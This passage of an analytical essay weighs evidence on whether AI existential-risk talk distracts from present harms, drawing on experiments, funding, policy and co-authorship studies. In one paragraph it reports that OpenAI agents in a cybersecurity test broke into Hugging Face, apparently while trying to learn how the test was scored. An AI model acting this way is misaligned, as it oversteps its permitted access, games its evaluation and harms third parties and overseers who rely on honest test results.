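The best evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024, each with different participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses before each experiment, which made it harder to choose hypotheses afterwards to fit the results.

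In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read five about immediate risks, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up probability and importance, so in the second experiment they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

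The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, although the effect was less certain when the question used a ten-point scale. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First measurement | Study 3 |
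|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (adjusted p below 0.01) | +0.12 (adjusted p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (adjusted p = 0.37) | +0.07 (adjusted p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1–10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (adjusted p = 0.051) | +0.11 (adjusted p = 0.67) |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. The adjustment accounts for the number of hypotheses tested. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69, and anyone who tests that many will probably find a few differences by luck.

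The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment is what we would expect if the distraction claim were true, and it narrowly misses that threshold. On its own, it would be a reason to worry. But the third experiment, which was larger and used the same impact scale, found a slight rise that was probably due to chance. It was not an exact repeat, because half of the people in the second experiment were British and none in the third were. Most of the other changes were also increases. Hoes and Gilardi's title is slightly too strong, but their more careful conclusion, that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, is sound.

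Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than of causing a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them, but they rated the impact of both about equally. This was true even of those who had just read about extinction.

However, years of news coverage could have a different effect from one set of headlines. People could also raise one rating without lowering another, while a legislator with time for one bill, or a foundation with one grant left, has to choose between issues. Hoes and Gilardi did not study anyone facing that choice.

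A later survey did make people choose. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages about AI to find out which would move Americans to sign a petition or contact a politician. They wrote three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 people each saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

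Trippenbach and colleagues overstate the result in their abstract, which calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Their method also only ranks the themes against each other, so a theme can come last without people dismissing it. They mention polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Respondents also often rejected the messages about inequality and mental health, which are present harms. None of the six themes was discrimination by AI systems, the subject of much of Gebru's research.

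Still, the weakest message seems unlikely to distract most people from the others. Trippenbach and colleagues found that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Several of the researchers work for a foundation that campaigns on AI risk, and they believe extinction is a real danger. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children anyway, because public pressure over those subjects could lead to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

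### Money and talent

There is less evidence on whether AI safety takes money from work on present harms. The field has rich donors, but the distraction claim requires that some of their money, or some of the researchers they pay, would otherwise have gone to that work. This is doubtful for much of the money from EA donors, who also fund malaria nets and pandemic prevention and might have given more to those instead.

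Anthropic's first two funding rounds raised $704 million, mostly from donors to EA causes. That is far more than the budget of any research institute like DAIR, but it was an investment in a company that builds language models, so not all of it counts as spending on safety research. Work on present harms also continued to receive money after existential risk became famous. In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. They might have given more if nobody had been talking about extinction, or less, since the general alarm about AI may have encouraged them to give.

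Erich Grunewald tried to test the distraction claim in a 2023 essay, *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. He looked at new policies, web searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates and the funding of organisations that work on present harms. He saw no sign that attention to existential risk had reduced any of them, though he considered no single measure conclusive. All kinds of interest in AI were growing quickly that year, so work on present harms could have grown, but less than it would have without the attention to existential risk.

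The claim is more plausible for talent. A student who wants to make AI less harmful might go into either field, and fellowships and prizes can influence the decision. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2023 on how elite universities such as Stanford had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse", but such reports don't show how many students there would otherwise have studied fairness. Both fields are small compared with companies' spending on more powerful models. Brauner and Chan wanted some of that money redirected to safety, transparency and research on social effects.

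### Laws and official agendas

Responding to the pause letter, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that hypothetical and long-term risks distract from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Bender told a committee of the US House of Representatives much the same, and pointed its members to biased decisions in housing, employment and criminal justice, and to the carbon AI systems emit and the water they use.

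Talk of extinction could plausibly draw legislators' attention from the harms AI does now, because they have little time and tend to follow the news. But a single measure can address both subjects. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with discrimination and also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, a setback for both causes.

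Britain is a better case for the critics. The government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and launched an AI Safety Institute, which it said would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime. The institute continued its AI safety work, testing whether advanced models behave as their developers intend, but it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

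The timing does not fit a simple story of distraction, though. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit that same month. If fear of extinction had been keeping bias off the agenda, bias should have gained attention as that fear lost influence, but in Britain it lost priority to national security. One institute in one country is weak evidence either way, and the ministers involved may have had reasons unrelated to the rivalry between AI ethics and AI safety.

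### Corporate responsibility

Gebru's main argument now is that talk of extinction protects companies. The 2023 statement had already argued that describing AI as a powerful mind hides the people who build it: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the public should ask what the company did, but describing the chatbot as a mind with its own plans makes that question easier to avoid.

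Gebru repeated the charge in October 2026, two days after Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other executives signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that claims of existential risk are overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In her view, executives advertise faulty products as superintelligent and then lobby to police themselves so that they avoid liability under existing laws.

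The White House agreement fits her account, because companies that warn of a catastrophe and then sign standards they are free to ignore have given up very little. But many people who fear extinction want rules that would heavily restrict companies. The pause letter called for safety protocols overseen by independent experts, and Brauner and Chan wanted governments to monitor large uses of computing power. They also pointed out that most people who signed the extinction statement were, like them, academics who did not work for the industry. Self-interest may explain some executives' warnings, but it doesn't explain the academics' warnings well.

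In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru linked AI companies' warnings about extinction to defence contracts and to the coming sale of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. She added that the companies were now using the same warnings as an excuse not to sell shares. Both could be true at different times, but a theory that explains going public and staying private equally well is difficult to test. She is more persuasive when she points out that the same people who say AI could bring utopia or kill everyone conclude that they should control it.

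Gebru's view that the claims are overblown has become harder to defend since 2023, when she and her co-authors called "powerful digital minds" imaginary. AI systems have since proved major theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. They have also escaped their limits. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform that Mitchell joined after Google. Loss of control has therefore already happened on a small scale.

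These incidents do not show that AI will cause human extinction. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, and breaking into one company's computers is very far from overpowering humanity. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan discussed the incidents and still rejected the predictions of doom. But the incidents do make it harder to sort AI's dangers into present harms and imaginary ones. Hugging Face suffered a real break-in, and the demand that builders answer for their systems applies to OpenAI's agents as much as to a biased hiring program.

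## How divided are the two research communities, and did the dismissals divide them?

Open letters and interviews show how a few prominent people view each other, but thousands of researchers publish on AI ethics or AI safety without taking part in the quarrel. Two recent studies examined whom these researchers work with and whether they discuss the other field's ideas.

### Who writes papers with whom

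In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these papers for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias", then used a language model to discard papers on other subjects. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They classified papers that matched only one set of terms as safety or ethics accordingly, and the remaining 9.5%, which matched both, as mixed.

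They then built a network linking any two researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Of the links, 83.1% joined two people on the same side. The sides are similar in size, so roughly half of the links would do so by chance.

The way authors are labelled guarantees part of this apparently deep division. An author's label comes from that author's papers, so two people who write a paper together share its keywords and tend to end up on the same side. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot have a co-author who has written only ethics papers, because their joint paper would count towards both records. Links between the sides can exist only if the calculation also assigns people with mixed records to one side or the other, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how it does so. Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, 51%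 have mixed records, 27% have written only safety papers and 22% have written only ethics papers.

The keywords are also broad. The safety list includes "testing" and "explainability", and the ethics list includes "copyright". Someone who tests image classifiers on blurry photographs can count as a safety researcher without having any opinion about extinction. So neither the 83.1% nor the 51% measures the split between people worried about extinction and those working against discrimination.

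Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-authorship steps separate researchers. A researcher is one step from their co-authors, two steps from their co-authors' co-authors, and so on. The table shows the share of researcher pairs connected by a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
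| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

To find out what chance would produce, they shuffled the labels among the same people and measured again. After the shuffle, 21.5% of pairs from opposite sides were within five steps of each other, compared with 16.9% in reality. But pairs on the same side also fall short of 21.5%, averaging 19.3%, so nearly half of the shortfall has nothing to do with crossing between the fields. Two ethics researchers are less likely to be within five steps of each other than an ethics researcher and a safety researcher are. Safety researchers are fairly well connected while ethics researchers are scattered, which doesn't look like two closely knit camps. By seven steps, the difference between cross-side pairs and the same-side average is small enough to be chance.

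The last measure uses the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of researchers from opposite sides. Roytburg and Miller found that 58.0% of these chains ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, and they conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals. But when the labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%. A few prolific people connect the whole network, and only about five percentage points are specific to the divide. Removing the 50 best-connected authors cut the figure to 13.2%, but it fell almost as low, to 14.1%, with random labels.

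Cross-field collaboration is therefore somewhat rarer than chance would predict, but the study overstates the gap. It also doesn't compare the two fields with other specialties. Researchers in computer vision and machine translation probably also write most of their papers with people in their own field, and that isn't usually taken as a sign of hostility.

### Who discusses whose ideas

People can learn from each other without writing papers together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked at what ethics and safety researchers write about each other's field. Their 1,775 ethics papers come from the two main AI ethics conferences, going back to 2018. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

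They had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engages with the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combines the two fields' ideas. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four combinations, each a different way of dealing with the other field.

| Way of engaging | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field in depth nor combines the two | 96.0% | 94.8% |
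| Compartmentalised coexistence | Includes both fields' concerns but barely discusses the other's positions | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field in order to reject its approach | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Critical bridging | Discusses the other field and builds something that serves both | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scores cannot show whether it is deliberate. A paper on bias in credit scoring, for example, has little reason to discuss whether humanity might lose control of AI. About 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mention the other field, usually in passing.

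Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side outright. Some argue, for example, that fears about loss of control assume AI systems work much better than many of those in use. This fits the public dispute, where critics from AI ethics have been more openly hostile. But only 32 papers reject the other side outright, 26 of them from ethics, while 59 connect the two fields. The main AI ethics conferences contain far less confrontation than Gebru's interviews would suggest.

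These small numbers depend heavily on the language model's classifications. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures partly reflect the influence of the model's reasons. The researchers also checked only 100 of the roughly 3,400 disengaged papers. If the model misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 more papers would belong in other categories, which is more than the total number of bridging papers found.

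Their account of what the fields have in common depends less on these scores, because one of the researchers labelled the papers' subjects by hand. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain how AI systems reach their decisions. Ethics researchers typically worry about a person who cannot challenge a refusal because the explanation is useless, while safety researchers want to see inside a model to monitor and control it. Both groups also study misleading benchmarks, poor records of training data, weak regulation, malicious use and systems that fail when conditions change.

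The two fields overlap most on values. Safety researchers have developed ways to train a model on human preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should follow. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI systems, compared with about 10% of the disengaged ones. The fields overlap much less on engineering. None of the 59 bridging papers covers making models robust against attack or unusual inputs, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

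That leaves few people working on the practical problem of conflicts between safeguards. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team could reasonably count the cleaner output as a success while an ethics team counted the bias as a failure, and the two teams would have to work together to find a method that avoids both toxicity and bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend studying such conflicts systematically.

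### Did the dismissals cause the division?

Neither study compares the fields before and after Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell. Roytburg and Miller have almost no data from before the dismissals. The conference version of their study shows that only 510 of the papers they studied date from 2020, and Gebru left in December of that year. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have earlier papers but combine all years when reporting the four ways of engaging. A better test would compare cross-field work from 2018 to 2020 with work from 2021 to late 2022, before the collapse of FTX, the arrival of ChatGPT and the pause letter.

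The disagreement is older than the dismissals. In 2016, four years before Gebru left Google, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made the distraction claim in *Nature*, arguing that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Gebru did not share those fears then either.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, suggest several deeper causes of the divide. The fields grew out of different disciplines. AI ethics draws on research into algorithmic bias and on the social study of science, while AI safety has roots in control theory. Their moral priorities also tend to differ, since safety researchers often try to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and ethics researchers pay most attention to people who are already worst off. Perhaps the most important difference is over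 how likely people are to build AI they cannot control. Someone who thinks this is nearly impossible will see money spent on preventing it as wasted, regardless of the dismissals at Google.

Bristow and colleagues warn that these are stereotypes and many people hold views from both sides. Yoshua Bengio, for example, had spoken for years about biased data, automated weapons and lost jobs before joining the call for a pause, as O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*.

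The timing suggests that later events did more than the dismissals to bring the quarrel into the open. Gebru's Wired article on effective altruism came almost two years after she left Google, and a few weeks after FTX collapsed. Bristow and colleagues note that the pause letter and the replies to it then made the tensions more widely known. Wallach (2023), an ethicist at the Carnegie Council, tried to calm the dispute that May. He attributed it to the fear that arguments about existential risk would distract from social justice, and warned against "a witch hunt among would-be allies and partners".

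But the dismissals did give the critics a grievance. Bristow and colleagues list professional punishment among AI ethics researchers' complaints, and add that the companies responsible often now invest in AI safety concerns, or at least claim to share them. A researcher who lost a job after criticising language models, and then saw the industry applaud people who warned of extinction, might well distrust those people even without disagreeing with them about the risks.

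### Hinton's remarks

The clearest evidence of this resentment came in May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Jake Tapper of CNN (2023) asked whether he wished he had done more to support whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton answered that their concerns were "rather different" from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He also thought it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company.

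Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it a privilege to pass over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

Meredith Whittaker, who had organised Google employees against a military contract, was harsher. She says Google pushed her out in 2019, although the company says she chose to leave. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she described Hinton's interviews as a "redemption tour" by someone who had shown no solidarity when Gebru, Mitchell and others were taking risks. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that colleagues who stay silent are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising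 concerns". She also objected to the word "existentially", because present harms can threaten the existence of the people who suffer them.

Hinton and Whittaker were using that word differently. Hinton was comparing the harms Gebru studied with the end of human control, and someone can think extinction would be worse than discrimination and still think discrimination is important. But he avoided Tapper's question, which was about support for colleagues. A person can defend a colleague's right to publish without sharing her priorities. Whittaker's point about silence is strong, and people who worry about extinction have as much reason as anyone to accept it, since they also need employees who can safely report danger.

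It is less clear that Hinton's silence counts against AI safety as a field. When Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell, he was one of the company's most famous scientists but not yet a leading voice on extinction. He told CNN in 2023 that he had "suddenly realized" how intelligent these systems were becoming. His critics were angry with a senior colleague who had failed to help, and they became angry with AI safety too once he was one of its best-known advocates. In 2021, some people on LessWrong and the EA Forum defended Gebru and Mitchell, while others avoided the subject.

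The dismissals probably made the quarrel more bitter and more personal. They also made Gebru famous and left her free to found DAIR and criticise the whole industry without an employer's approval. But Crawford and Calo had made the central complaint long before, and neither Mitchell nor Whittaker said that the dismissals turned them against fears of extinction. If Google had published the Stochastic Parrots paper and kept Gebru and Mitchell, people would probably still have argued over the pause letter, though perhaps with more trust.

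### Attempts at repair

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring the fields together and held its first conference in 2025. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second. They praise the association but point out that even its calls for papers tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They would like some tracks to require papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared tests, in which a model would have to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. Their data end in 2025, too early to show whether the association has changed who works with whom.

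Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are more cautious about merging the communities. They want researchers to cooperate on particular problems, but think separate groups may notice things a single group would miss. They acknowledge that funding and lobbying, which they did not study, may be the main causes of confrontation. If so, joint conferences will achieve little while the two fields depend on different donors and companies.

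Mitchell and fifteen co-authors make a different proposal in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which asks researchers to pursue many specific goals. It warns of an "illusion of consensus", in which people talk about AGI as if they agreed on what it was, and of "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. Mitchell and her co-authors welcome open disagreement about goals because it reveals conflicts between values. If the field does need one common goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

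People who fear extinction could support much of this, since many of them also want companies to stop racing towards AGI. But it would not settle their main dispute with AI ethics. A company could build a dangerous system even if no one had agreed on a definition of AGI, and safety researchers would still want to know how to control it.

Mitchell remains sceptical of both the hopes and the fears about AI. TIME's *Margaret Mitchell* places her in a "third camp", which holds that AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of the end of the world helps the companies selling AI. The claim about AI's power, like Gebru's similar view, has become harder to defend as the systems have improved. The headline of a later interview, the Financial Times' *Margaret Mitchell* (2025), quotes her description of AGI as "just vibes and snake oil". When TIME asked what about AI kept her awake at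 night, she said it was less the technology than "the culture that is creating it".

Mitchell also thinks interest in her own field has faded. In All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, she credited Gebru and Joy Buolamwini with making people care about bias in AI, but said people no longer cared as much, although the problem "has not been fixed". She compared the change to a pendulum swing and did not blame AI safety for it.
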